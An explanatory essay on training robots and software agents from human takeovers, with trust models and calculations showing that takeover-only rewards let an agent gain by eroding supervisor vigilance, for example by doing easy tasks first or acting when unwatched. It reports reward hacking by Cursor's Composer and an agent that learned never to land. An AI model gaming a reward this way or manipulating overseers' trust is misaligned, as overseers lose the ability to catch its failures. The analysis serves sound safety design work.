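# Training agents on human takeovers: the incentive to manage the supervisor's trust instead of behaving well

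## Takeovers as a training signal, and how trust affects them

Many robots, cars and software agents work under a human supervisor who can stop them or take control, which is called a takeover. Engineers use takeovers as training data. The agent receives a penalty for whatever it was doing when the human stepped in, and over many rounds it learns to do that less. But people step in partly because of what an agent does and partly because of what they expect from it.

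*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that clears a table while a person watches. The table holds three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass, all of which the arm can handle. A participant who is new to the robot sees it reach for the glass, fears the glass will break, and stops the arm. Her caution makes sense under the experiment's scoring, in which a safely cleared glass earned 3 points, a broken one lost 9 and a takeover scored zero. Someone who cares only about points should let the arm try if she thinks it will succeed more than three times in four. Her choice therefore depends on her estimate of the arm's success rate, and the true rate matters only as far as she knows it.

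A training procedure that treats this takeover as the robot's mistake teaches the robot to avoid a glass it can lift. The opposite error occurs when the robot is clumsy and the participant trusts it. She does not step in, so the robot is not penalized for breaking the glass unless something else in the training counts breakages.

### Why trainers use takeovers

An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number, the reward, after each action, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, usually with later rewards counting a little less. The algorithm uses value to link a late result to an early action. For example, a car that enters a bend too fast is in a low-value situation well before it leaves the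 road.

Someone has to supply the agent's reward, and for most physical tasks, such as folding a towel, it is hard to write a formula that measures good performance. Trainers can instead demonstrate the task and have the agent imitate them, but then the agent also learns their faults, and people tend to be clumsy when they steer a robot arm by remote control.

Takeovers avoid both problems. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that it is often easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well. Its example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The car would do better to learn to avoid such situations than to copy the braking. The method, reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, therefore bases its reward on when the human steps in. Nobody has to write a reward function for the task, and the human's correction need not be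 good.

An earlier example is *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), in which a person watched an agent play Atari games for about four and a half hours. The person blocked any action that was about to cause one of a few predefined catastrophes and penalized the agent for attempting it. The overseer had to see the catastrophe coming but didn't need to be good at the game.

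Robot-training methods use takeovers in several ways. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robot hands, penalises the steps leading up to a takeover, with the heaviest penalty on the last one. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) plots the share of recent robot steps under human control as its main measure of progress, though it also reports how often the finished policy succeeds. According to the survey of earlier work in *UniIntervene++* (2026), the robot-learning system Sirius treats takeovers both as corrective labels and as evidence of human trust. These two uses can conflict, because the more a takeover reflects the supervisor's trust, the weaker it is as evidence about the robot's action.

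### Three causes of a missing takeover

Training on takeovers also means training on their absence, which is far more common. Luo and colleagues are open about what they assume here: the supervisor is more likely to step in when the agent takes a bad action. Where that holds, a step without a takeover is probably a decent step. But a takeover can be missing for any of these reasons:

- The action was good, and there was nothing to stop.
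- The supervisor saw a doubtful action and let it pass because she trusted the agent.
- The supervisor was not looking.

An agent can lower its takeover rate (the share of steps, tasks or episodes in which the supervisor takes over) by doing better work, by winning more trust than its work deserves, or by acting while the supervisor's attention is elsewhere. Training that only penalises takeovers rewards all three equally. This is the central problem with takeovers as a training signal, and it means that a falling takeover rate doesn't prove the agent's work has improved.

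People were failing to take over from faulty automation long before anyone trained systems on takeovers. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to rely on machines, describes pilots who failed to take manual control while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320. It also describes the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Training that navigation system only on takeovers would have counted those 24 hours as faultless, because the crew didn't take over.

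Some setups remove or isolate one cause by design. In the Atari experiments the human watched every frame, so inattention could hardly explain a missing block. Saunders and colleagues thought the labour this required would be infeasible for harder games. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, isolates inattention in an environment that punishes a forbidden shortcut only while a supervisor is present. The agent can observe whether one is.

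Outside the laboratory, several causes often act at once, and they are hard to separate afterwards even with plenty of data. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Approving a change is roughly equivalent to not taking over. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of the reviewers' experience to 0.79 in the last tenth. Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers had learned from experience that the code was good, a growing backlog pushed them towards approval, or approving had become a habit. They favour habit, arguing that reviewers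 who had only changed their opinion of the code would have kept inspecting it as closely as before.

I would be a mistake to lean on that too heavily.

Better code would also attract fewer comments, and the study did not measure code quality directly. As a control, it found that approvals of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same months. This rules out the possibility that reviewers became more lenient in general, but not that the agents improved.

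### Trust, calibration and self-confidence

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because there is too little time or because switching it on is too much trouble. For a supervisor who can stop an agent at any moment, trust amounts to expecting the agent to do the task well when left alone.

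Trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's reliability. The participant who saved the wine glass trusted the agent too little. Unwarranted trust, which Lee and See call overtrust, is more trust than the agent's reliability on the task at hand justifies. The task matters because trust can be more or less specific to one function of a machine. Someone who has watched a robot arm clear three bottles has good evidence about how it handles bottles and much weaker evidence about how it handles glasses.

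A supervisor's self-confidence is how well she expects to do the task by hand. In the 1990s, Lee and Moray compared it with trust to explain when operators switch to manual control. A supervisor with little self-confidence may leave a poor agent running because she expects to do worse, and training will reward the agent for the absence of a takeover in that case too.

Trust acts on takeovers by two routes, which Zahedi and Sreedharan (2021), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, build into a model of a robot and its supervisor. At trust level *i* the supervisor watches with probability ω(*i*), which falls as trust rises. If she does watch and sees something unexpected, she is also slower to stop it when her trust is high. Write *q*(*i*) for the chance that a watching supervisor stops a given flawed action, and the chance of a takeover is

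ω(*i*) × *q*(*i*).

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a wary supervisor watches 90% of the time and stops 80% of the flawed actions she sees. She therefore stops 72 of every 100 flawed actions. Once she trusts the agent, she watches half the time and stops 40% of the flawed actions she sees, or 20 of every 100. Takeovers have fallen by almost three quarters, but the agent is exactly as error-prone as before, and the number of flawed actions that go through has risen from 28 to 80 per 100.

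How much a supervisor watches and when she steps in can depend on more than trust, although Zahedi and Sreedharan assume that trust alone determines both. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) gives the supervisor a second task and models takeovers as depending on her engagement in that task as well as on trust. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how people grant permissions to AI assistants, described clicking through familiar prompts out of fatigue or time pressure, which can happen without any growth in trust. Experience doesn't always reduce takeovers either. Usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) show that experienced users of the coding agent Claude Code switched on automatic approval more often and also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble.

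Still, there is evidence that people check an agent's work less after it has done well. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with coding agents, participants caught a hidden defect more often when it came right after a visible failure. A single correct interaction in between weakened this effect. One success is weak evidence of reliability, so checking less after it looks more like unwarranted trust than calibration.

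### Planned trust management and learned habits

An agent can learn to manage its supervisor's trust without intending to deceive. Its behaviour varies during training, and the algorithm makes the variants that are followed by fewer takeovers more frequent, whatever the reason for the difference. If smooth, unhesitating movements reassure supervisors, the agent will learn to move that way, even on tasks at which it often fails. Because an action's value includes its effect on future rewards, an action that raises trust now can also earn credit for avoiding takeovers later.

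*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives a clear example of such selection. Its simulated supervisor stops a lander that descends too quickly near the ground. An agent can avoid this by landing gently or by staying away from the ground, and the agent trained with RLIF learned to stay away, so it never landed. Trust played no part, since the probability of a takeover in the paper's theory depends only on the situation and the action. But if the supervisor's vigilance varied, the same pressure would favour whatever lowers it.

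Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, expect this for agents built on language models. A tired overseer approves quickly and accepts any fluent explanation. If developers treat those approvals as successes, training can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, even if no developer intends it. Their position paper presents this loop as a possibility, and nobody has yet measured it from end to end. Dropping the takeover penalty would not entirely remove the pressure either. An agent rewarded for finishing a task may learn to avoid being stopped because being stopped keeps it from finishing, as *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes.

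Other agents are designed to manage trust and are given a model of it. The table-clearing robot can't observe the person's trust directly, so it estimates it from her takeovers. Its trust dynamics model describes how trust changes after each success, failure or takeover, and its trust-behaviour model describes how likely she is to step in at each level of trust. This setup is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of sequential choice in which the agent must infer part of the state. The planner can use it to work out that clearing the bottles first will make a takeover at the wine glass less likely. Zahedi and Sreedharan's robot likewise spends effort early on plans that the human expects, so that it can later follow more efficient and more surprising ones while she watches less.

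*Inference of Human's Observation Strategy for Monitoring Robot's Behavior* (2019) raises the possibility that a robot could use the same foresight to behave safely until the human stops observing it, then break her trust when the stakes are high. The paper leaves this problem for later work and reports no robot that behaved this way.

Planned trust management is easier to evaluate than learned trust management. When an agent plans with an explicit trust model, an engineer can see how the planner expects each action to affect the supervisor's trust, and can change the objective if those effects are undesirable. An agent that has learned habits that raise trust may have no variable representing trust, and its designers may never have considered trust. Evaluators can detect these habits only by comparing how often supervisors stop the agent with how well it actually works.

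## Choosing what a takeover costs the agent

A trainer who uses takeovers has to decide how much reward the agent loses for each one, which step the penalty applies to, and whether anything besides takeovers affects the reward. The last choice matters most for failures by the agent that the supervisor does not stop. If the agent also loses reward for these failures, it gains less from a less watchful supervisor.

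### RLIF: a takeover penalty and no other reward

RLIF is the barest design in use. Training runs in rounds:

1. The algorithm trains the policy on all the data collected so far.
2. The agent works while a supervisor watches.
3. If she takes over at step *t*, the step before it gets a reward of −1. All other steps get 0.
4. She may steer for a few steps before handing back control. Her steps join the data along with the agent's.

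The agent can therefore raise its total reward only by having fewer or later takeovers. A failure that the supervisor doesn't prevent lowers that reward only if it later leads to a takeover.

For their simulations and their theory, Luo and colleagues needed a rule for when the supervisor steps in. The rule compares the agent's action in situation *s* with the action she would have chosen herself. The measure is a reference value function, Q_ref(*s*, *a*): the total reward to expect after action *a* if a reference policy makes every later choice. The probability of a takeover is

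β if Q_ref(*s*, supervisor's action) > Q_ref(*s*, agent's action) + δ,

1 − β otherwise.

δ is how much worse the agent's action may be before she objects, and β is how reliably she follows her own standard. With β at 0.95, a typical setting, she stops 95% of the actions that fall short by more than δ and interrupts 5% of the rest. The reference policy can control the robot much better than she can.

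From this rule Luo and colleagues derive a limit on how far the trained agent can fall short of the best possible policy:

V* − V_agent ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_sup) + δε / (1 − γ)

Each V is the average total true task reward that a policy earns from the task's starting situations. V* is for the best possible policy, V_agent for the trained agent, V_ref for the reference policy and V_sup for the supervisor's own control. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less each later reward counts. ε is the share of visited situations in which the agent's action differs from the supervisor's, or the same share for the reference policy, whichever is larger.

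The minimum on the right means that the agent should perform close to the better of the policy the supervisor judges by and the policy she acts on. The last term is the extra shortfall that her tolerance allows. If, for illustration, δ is 0.1, ε is 0.2 and γ is 0.99, this term is 0.02 / 0.01 = 2, compared with a total of 100 for a perfect agent earning 1 per step.

### Why the bound says nothing about trust

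The proof shows where trust would have to enter. Giving the agent a reward of 1 for each step without a takeover ranks policies in the same way as the −1 penalty. An acceptable action then has an expected reward of β and a flawed one 1 − β, so the acceptable action has the higher expected reward as long as β is above one half. Luo and colleagues also assume that the supervisor's own action always passes her test, so an acceptable action exists in every situation. The agent can therefore get the maximum expected reward everywhere and has no reason to prefer one situation to another. Each step then loses at most δ, and adding up the discounted losses gives the final term.

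In this argument, the supervisor's β and δ don't depend on what she has seen before; they are the same after a hundred successes as after a crash. The rule also can't represent the trusting supervisor from the earlier example, who stopped 20 of every 100 flawed actions, because setting β to 0.2 to match that rate would make her interrupt 80% of sound actions.

Separate takeover rates for flawed and sound actions would fix that, and the proof would still hold if the rates stayed fixed and flawed actions always had the higher rate. The proof fails if the rates depend on the agent's record or manner, because an action that does the task slightly worse but reassures the supervisor can then gain more from preventing later takeovers than it loses on the task.

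The lander that learned never to land shows that the assumption can fail even when trust is not involved. Hovering forever is a poor choice under any value function that rewards landing, so a supervisor following RLIF's rule would have intervened, but the simulated supervisor did not.

### How well RLIF works

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on three simulated tasks: a robotic hand that turns a pen, a two-legged walker and a hopper. They trained simulated supervisors of varying skill and compared takeovers that followed the value-based rule with takeovers at random times. Scores on the pen task are percentage success rates. On the other two tasks, a score of 100 matches a reference expert.

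| Task | Value-based takeovers | Random takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Pen, average over supervisors | 77.8 | 35.1 |
| Walker, average over supervisors | 103.8 | 67.1 |
| Hopper, average over supervisors | 108.5 | 90.9 |
| Walker, strongest supervisor | 109.0 | 106.5 |
| Walker, weakest supervisor | 102.9 | 19.1 |

The timing of takeovers carries information about the task, and it matters most when the supervisor's own control is poor. With a strong supervisor, randomly timed takeovers did almost as well on the walker, probably because her steps carry no penalty while the agent's sometimes do, which pushes the agent towards copying her.

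The quality of the supervisor's judgement also matters. When Luo and colleagues replaced the reference value function with one learned from a very weak policy, the score of the walker trained under the weakest supervisor fell from 102.9 to 33.6.

When takeovers have little to do with quality, those that depend on the supervisor's trust are probably worse than random ones. Random takeovers only add noise to training, because the agent can't influence them. When takeovers depend on trust, the agent can influence them, so training will push it in a consistent direction. The fall from 77.8 to 35.1 in the random condition measures lost information, but not what an agent might gain by managing the supervisor's trust.

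RLIF also worked with a human operator. A robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in about 20 minutes and succeeded in all 20 test trials. It learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds and succeeded in 95% of trials. These success rates don't depend on takeovers, so they show that the robot actually improved at the tasks. But the operator was an expert who watched closely for a short session, so their vigilance had little opportunity to drift.

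Later results give less support to the takeover rule. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, for about 200,000 steps in all. The gap between the agent's action and the best available one was nearly the same at steps where the person took over as at steps where they didn't. People instead took over after the robot had made no progress, or gone backward, for a while.

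A model built on this finding makes the chance of a takeover depend on how much the situation has improved over the last several steps. Its ranking of six training methods exactly matched the ranking from tests with real users, while the ranking under RLIF's rule matched less closely. The tests involved four people and two simulated tasks, and RLIF failed to learn in them within the available number of steps.

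The study had only eight participants, all working in simulation, but its result undermines the idea that a takeover judges the current action. It also suggests a way for the agent to avoid takeovers that the RLIF bound does not account for. The study measured progress with a value function trained on the task, but a supervisor can react only to the progress she perceives. A robot that keeps moving purposefully may therefore delay a takeover without getting any closer to finishing the task.

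### Costs that depend on disagreement

A flat penalty also punishes the wrong action when the supervisor reacts late. By the time a safety driver grabs the wheel, the car may already be steering out of trouble. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, address this with a method called HACO. It charges the agent only at the first step of a takeover, and the charge depends on how far the two actions differ:

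cost = 1 − cos(angle between the agent's action and the supervisor's action)

The cost is 0 when the agent's and the human's actions point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. A constant cost did worse in an ablation, a test that changes one part of a method at a time.

HACO has no task reward. It learns a value estimate from takeovers, raising the estimate for what the supervisor did and lowering it for what the agent was about to do. The agent then maximises this estimate minus the penalties it expects for takeovers, plus a bonus for varied behaviour.

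The penalty for takeovers discourages the agent from provoking them. Without it, the value estimate describes the agent and the human as a pair, so the agent can do well by making the human drive. Li and colleagues describe a car near the edge of the road that steers off it, which forces the supervisor to take over and demonstrate. Dropping the penalty to remove the incentive to manage trust could therefore bring back an incentive to provoke takeovers.

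Scaling the penalty for a takeover by how much the driver's actions differ from the agent's eases one problem with trust. If a nervous driver takes the wheel and then steers much as the car was steering, the agent receives almost no penalty, so it has less to gain from reassuring her about driving that was already sound. It can still gain from reassuring her about flawed driving, because a takeover would reveal a large disagreement and there is no penalty if she doesn't take over.

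The formula also leaves out the strength of an action. If an action consists of steering and pedal position, gentle braking and emergency braking in a straight line have the same direction, so the cost of the difference between them is 0. HACO's value estimate can still be higher for the harder braking, but only if the supervisor took over.

Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *HAIM-DRL*, use a similar approach for a car leading a line of human-driven vehicles. They also drop the task reward, penalise takeovers, and treat driving that the expert leaves alone as acceptable to her. To bound the risk of failure during training, they explicitly assume that at each step the chance that the expert fails to take over from an unsafe action is below some small number κ. If trust makes the expert less watchful, κ rises and the bound weakens, because κ has to cover even the steps where she is least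 watchful.

HAIM-DRL has one penalty that doesn't depend on a human reaction. A traffic model predicts how the car's current action will affect the speed of the vehicles behind it, and the agent loses reward for disturbing them. Sudden braking can therefore reduce the agent's reward even if the supervisor never notices it, but this penalty doesn't apply to a dangerous manoeuvre that leaves the following traffic undisturbed.

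### Keeping a reward for the task

The obvious remedy is to keep a task reward alongside the takeover penalty. Saunders and colleagues did this in their Atari experiments, where the agent received a penalty instead of the game's reward when an action was blocked, and the normal game reward on all other steps. Once the human had supplied enough examples, a classifier trained on her decisions did the blocking. Agents can find catastrophic actions that such a classifier fails to recognise.

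Games differ in whether their reward penalizes a failure that the supervisor doesn't block. In *Pong*, the designated catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which the game does not penalize. In *Road Runner*, it was losing a life on the first level. Losing one at the right moment let the agent replay part of the level and score more points than it would have by moving on, so the game rewarded the failure that the supervisor was supposed to prevent.

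Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received the penalty for every catastrophe but had nobody to block them. The penalty was very large, and in *Pong* and *Road Runner* it exceeded the total reward an agent could earn in an episode. The agents still never stopped causing catastrophes entirely. In *Pong* this was because they forgot what they had learned. As catastrophes became rare, the agents were penalized less often, and the probability of a catastrophic action at times climbed back to 0.3. A low takeover rate late in training is therefore a poor reason to remove the supervisor, even when the rate is low because the agent is behaving well.

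*Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) penalises a simulated car as much when the supervisor takes over as when it crashes because nobody intervened. The car gains 10 points for completing a manoeuvre and loses 10 for a collision, with smaller terms for speed or steering. It also loses 10 points on the first step of a takeover, but the later steps under human control carry no penalty.

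The remaining cases are near misses. Suppose a reckless merge causes a collision three times in ten when nobody intervenes. Ignoring the smaller terms, the agent loses 3 points on average if the supervisor lets the merge continue and 10 if she stops it. The agent still gains from her inattention, though less than under RLIF, where an unstopped merge would carry no penalty.

The experiments could not show whether a car would exploit this, because Wu and colleagues replaced the human with a model that took over under the same conditions in every training run. But they excluded the takeover penalty from the average reward they measured during training, so a car could not raise that average merely by avoiding takeovers.

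Q-OIL rewards the agent for completing the task and gives it a bonus, instead of a penalty, on the steps in which the human is in control. The bonus steers the agent towards what the human tried, while the task reward ultimately determines what counts as success.

A naive version would teach the agent to provoke takeovers, because the actions just before one would get some of the credit for the bonus. Teegavarapu and colleagues avoid this with two value estimates. One includes the bonus and guides the policy. The other counts only task reward and is used to value all future steps, so the bonus cannot spread back to the actions that led to the takeover. Without this separation, performance fell as they raised the bonus.

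In tests on real robots, Q-OIL succeeded 10 to 50 percentage points more often than the methods it was compared with, and it needed almost 30% less human effort. On a two-armed task that required putting a bottle into a backpack's side pocket, it succeeded in half the trials, while the best competing method never did. Its important feature for the trust problem is that it does not reward the agent simply for avoiding a takeover, so an agent that fails unnoticed still misses the reward for success.

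| Design | What it assumes about the supervisor | What an unprevented failure costs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues (RLIF) | She is more likely to stop worse actions | Nothing |
| Li and colleagues (HACO) | She steps in when needed and shows a better action | Nothing |
| Huang and colleagues (HAIM-DRL) | She rarely misses an unsafe action | Only the predicted disturbance to traffic |
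| Saunders and colleagues (blocking) | She recognises every catastrophe in time | Whatever the game takes away, possibly nothing |
| Wu and colleagues (penalty plus driving reward) | She steps in only when the agent drives badly | 10 points for a collision, little for a near miss |
| Teegavarapu and colleagues (Q-OIL) | She steps in when progress stalls, and may correct badly | The missed reward for success |

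The main argument against a task reward is that people write bad ones. Huang and colleagues cite a survey in which 89% of expert practitioners said their own reward function was suboptimal. But a trainer can penalize failures without a complete description of good driving. A collision sensor or a check that the bottle is in the pocket can catch some failures, and takeovers can cover the rest. For a trainer worried about trust, adding such a check should matter more than refining the size or shape of the takeover penalty.

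### Coding agents trained on users' reactions

Developers of coding agents get a signal much like a takeover when users reject suggestions, undo edits or complain. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on such reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor deploys a version of the model, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests the update before releasing it. A full cycle takes about five hours.

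Their post does not list the parts of the reward. A reinforcement learning course from Daily Dose of Data Science, which dates the post to March 2026, gives as examples whether the user kept an edit and whether she sent a dissatisfied follow-up. The post itself reports these as results of a comparison between model versions, in which edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

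Cursor reported reward hacking in its model Composer, meaning that the model raised its reward without doing the intended work better. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded every training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, which kept those failures out of its training data. Cursor responded by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

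The other case was harder to classify as a fault. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not be penalized for code it had not written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Users often want such questions, but the reward never discouraged asking more, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

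In both cases, training favoured behaviour that avoided an unfavourable judgement without improving the code, much as the lander avoided takeovers by staying in the air. Neither case shows that Composer influenced anyone's trust, but both show that this kind of selection happens in a commercial product trained on real users, and that it can lead the model to exploit gaps its developers had not foreseen.

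Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users, because people trying to get work done object when a model fails them. This argument is persuasive for failures that users notice. The falling edit rate also showed up in Cursor's own statistics, but unwarranted trust would be harder to spot there. A user who stops reading edits closely will keep more of them and complain less, so both measures will improve.

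Designers also choose how to treat silence. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes training a code-completion model through the open-source tool Continue. If the user does not press Tab within ten seconds, the suggestion counts as rejected. This reverses the default in RLIF, where the agent is not penalized when the supervisor does nothing. The model can no longer benefit from a user who isn't looking, though it can still benefit from one who presses Tab without reading.

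Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours between users' visits, so people will judge finished results instead of single edits. They expect this feedback to be rarer but clearer. Each user will also have far more code to check before reacting.

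## Working out what a gain in trust is worth to the agent

An agent that loses reward for takeovers can gain by doing better work or by winning more trust, and a short calculation shows which increases its reward more. The calculation needs a takeover rule that includes the supervisor's trust. In RLIF's rule, the chance of a takeover depends only on the situation and the agent's action, so it can't be used here.

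Let *f* be the chance that the agent's attempt at a task would fail if nobody stepped in, and let *T* be the supervisor's trust on a scale from 0 to 1. She stops an attempt that would fail with probability *h*(*T*) and one that would succeed with probability *g*(*T*). For each task,

takeover rate = *f* × *h*(*T*) + (1 − *f*) × *g*(*T*)

unprevented failures = *f* × (1 − *h*(*T*))

Better work lowers *f*, but this reduces takeovers only if the supervisor interrupts failing attempts more often than sound ones. The reduction is proportional to the difference between *h* and *g*. Extra trust lowers both *h* and *g*, so it reduces takeovers even when she can't tell failing attempts from sound ones. The size of this reduction depends on how quickly trust grows and how strongly she responds to it.

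### Trust compared with self-confidence

*Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak, 2017) restates Lee and Moray's rule that people will often do without automation if their confidence in doing a task themselves exceeds their trust in the automation.

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments in which people ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could choose between automatic and manual control. Faults lowered trust gradually, over several trials. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's personal bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much people used the three automatic controllers. Operators also checked automation more often when they didn't trust it.

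Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, turned these ideas into equations. At each step,

new trust = (1 − *s*) × old trust + *s* × perceived capability of the automation + noise

Self-confidence follows the same equation, with the operator's perceived manual capability in place of the automation's. The number *s*, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to new evidence. The operator's preference for automation is her trust minus her self-confidence. She switches to manual control when this preference falls below −θ and back to automation when it rises above θ, so small fluctuations don't make her switch back and forth.

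Because of the threshold, the same gain in trust can be worth a lot or very little. A supervisor with a self-confidence of 0.8 and a θ of 0.27, the value that Gao and Lee found suited their data, takes over when her trust drops below 0.53. If she trusts an agent at 0.55, one small disappointment could lead her to take over, so a little more trust is valuable to the agent. If she trusts it at 0.9, extra trust only widens an already large margin above the threshold.

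That reserve can keep a faulty agent in control for longer. Suppose *s* is 0.5 and a fault cuts the capability she perceives to 0.3. Ignoring noise, trust that started at 0.7 falls to 0.5 and she takes over at once. Trust that started at 0.9 falls to 0.6, which is still above her limit, so the agent stays in control for one more step, until trust falls to 0.45 and she takes over.

### Counting successes and failures

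A simpler model of trust keeps two running totals. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulate a robot that scans buildings for threats and advises a human partner whether to put on protective gear. They represent her trust by a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. Each time the robot turns out to be right, α goes up by 10. Each time it turns out to be wrong, β goes up by 20. Average trust is

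*T* = α / (α + β)

and the partner follows the robot's advice with this probability.

Failures count double because people tend to react more strongly to automation's failures than to its successes. The model also makes trust more stable as experience accumulates. Starting from α = β = 50, one success raises trust from 0.50 to 0.55, while the tenth success in a row raises it only from 0.74 to 0.75.

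When trust is higher, it takes more successes to make up for one failure: two at a trust of 0.50 and six at 0.75. A trusted agent therefore has a good reason to avoid visible failures, but in this model it can do so by hiding them as well as by preventing them, because trust depends on the performance the human perceives. *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* supports this assumption. In its two process-control experiments, operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they perceived the automation to be.

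### Easy successes before a risky task

The Beta model can quantify the incentive. The example below is a calculation, not an experiment, and it adapts the model from following advice to human takeovers.

An agent has to do a risky task that it fails 40% of the time. The supervisor starts with α = β = 50 and takes over the risky task with probability 1 − *T*, whether or not the attempt would have failed. Before the risky task, the agent can do some easy tasks. It always succeeds at these, and the supervisor lets it finish them.

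| What the agent does | Trust | Takeovers on the risky task | Unprevented failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with the risky task | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Does 5 easy tasks first | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Does 10 easy tasks first | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Starts with the risky task, having halved its true failure rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Doing the ten easy tasks first halves the takeovers and raises unprevented failures by half, although the agent is no better at the risky task. Halving the true failure rate halves the unprevented failures but leaves the takeover rate unchanged. An agent that loses reward only for takeovers therefore learns to do the easy tasks first and gains nothing from learning to do the risky one well. If it has to do all eleven tasks anyway, it can reduce takeovers just by choosing their order.

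In practice, the agent's improvement would also raise trust, but only after the supervisor had seen the agent do many risky tasks. Successes on easy tasks raise trust sooner.

In the example, the supervisor can't tell at all whether an attempt is going to fail, which is an extreme case. Suppose instead that at a trust of 0.50 she stops 75% of failing attempts and 25% of sound ones, and that at 0.75 she stops 50% and 10%. The takeover rate then starts at 0.45. Halving the failure rate lowers it to 0.35, but the ten easy successes lower it to 0.26, so building trust still reduces takeovers more. If she stayed more watchful, and at a trust of 0.75 still stopped 70% of failing attempts and 20% of sound ones, the easy successes would only lower the rate to 0.40, and halving the failure rate would reduce takeovers more.

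### Adding a penalty for failures

The same figures show how large a penalty for failures would have to be. Let each takeover cost the agent *K* and each unprevented failure cost it *F*. In the original example, the ten easy successes save 0.25 takeovers and add 0.10 unprevented failures, so they are worth

0.25*K* − 0.10*F*

to the agent. Halving the failure rate at unchanged trust is worth 0.10*F*. Doing better work becomes the more profitable choice once *F* is more than 1.25 times *K*, and extra trust stops being profitable altogether once *F* is more than 2.5 times *K*.

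Equal penalties for takeovers and collisions are therefore not enough here. Wu and colleagues penalized their simulated car 10 points for either one. With those numbers, the easy successes would be worth 1.5 points on the risky task, while halving the failure rate would be worth only 1 point.

More generally, when takeovers happen with probability 1 − *T*, extra trust benefits the agent as long as

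*f* < *K* / *F*

This is a reasonable condition if the two penalties match how bad takeovers and failures are for people. A supervisor who knew the failure rate would also want to leave the agent alone when its expected failures would do less harm than stepping in. The problem arises when the training process misses failures. If it detects only one failure in five, the effective penalty is *F* / 5, and the agent benefits from being trusted at failure rates up to five times as high.

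### A supervisor who keeps a running total of faults

In some settings a takeover ends the agent's work altogether. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model this as a Termination Markov Decision Process (TerMDP). Each action has a cost that reflects how much the supervisor dislikes it. The agent can't see these costs. The supervisor adds them up, and at each step she ends the episode with probability

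1 / (1 + exp(−(total cost so far − *b*)))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The bias *b* sets how patient she is before any cost has built up.

Tennenholtz and colleagues allow costs to be negative, so that satisfactory behaviour can make up for earlier mistakes. Because the formula uses only the total, satisfactory behaviour can also make up for later mistakes.

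With a bias of 3, the chance of termination is 5% per step when the total is zero. An action of cost 2 raises that chance to 27%. If the agent has first earned goodwill worth −2, the same action only brings the total back to zero, so the chance is 5%.

Goodwill keeps helping the agent after that step, because the total doesn't reset. If the agent takes the disliked action and then four neutral steps, it gets through all five steps 21% of the time without goodwill and 78% of the time with it.

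A TerMDP has no takeover penalty, but termination still hurts the agent because it can't collect any more reward. If 20 steps remain and each is worth 1 point, cutting the chance of termination at one step from 27% to 5% is worth about 4.4 points. An agent rewarded only for its task can therefore have a strong incentive to earn goodwill.

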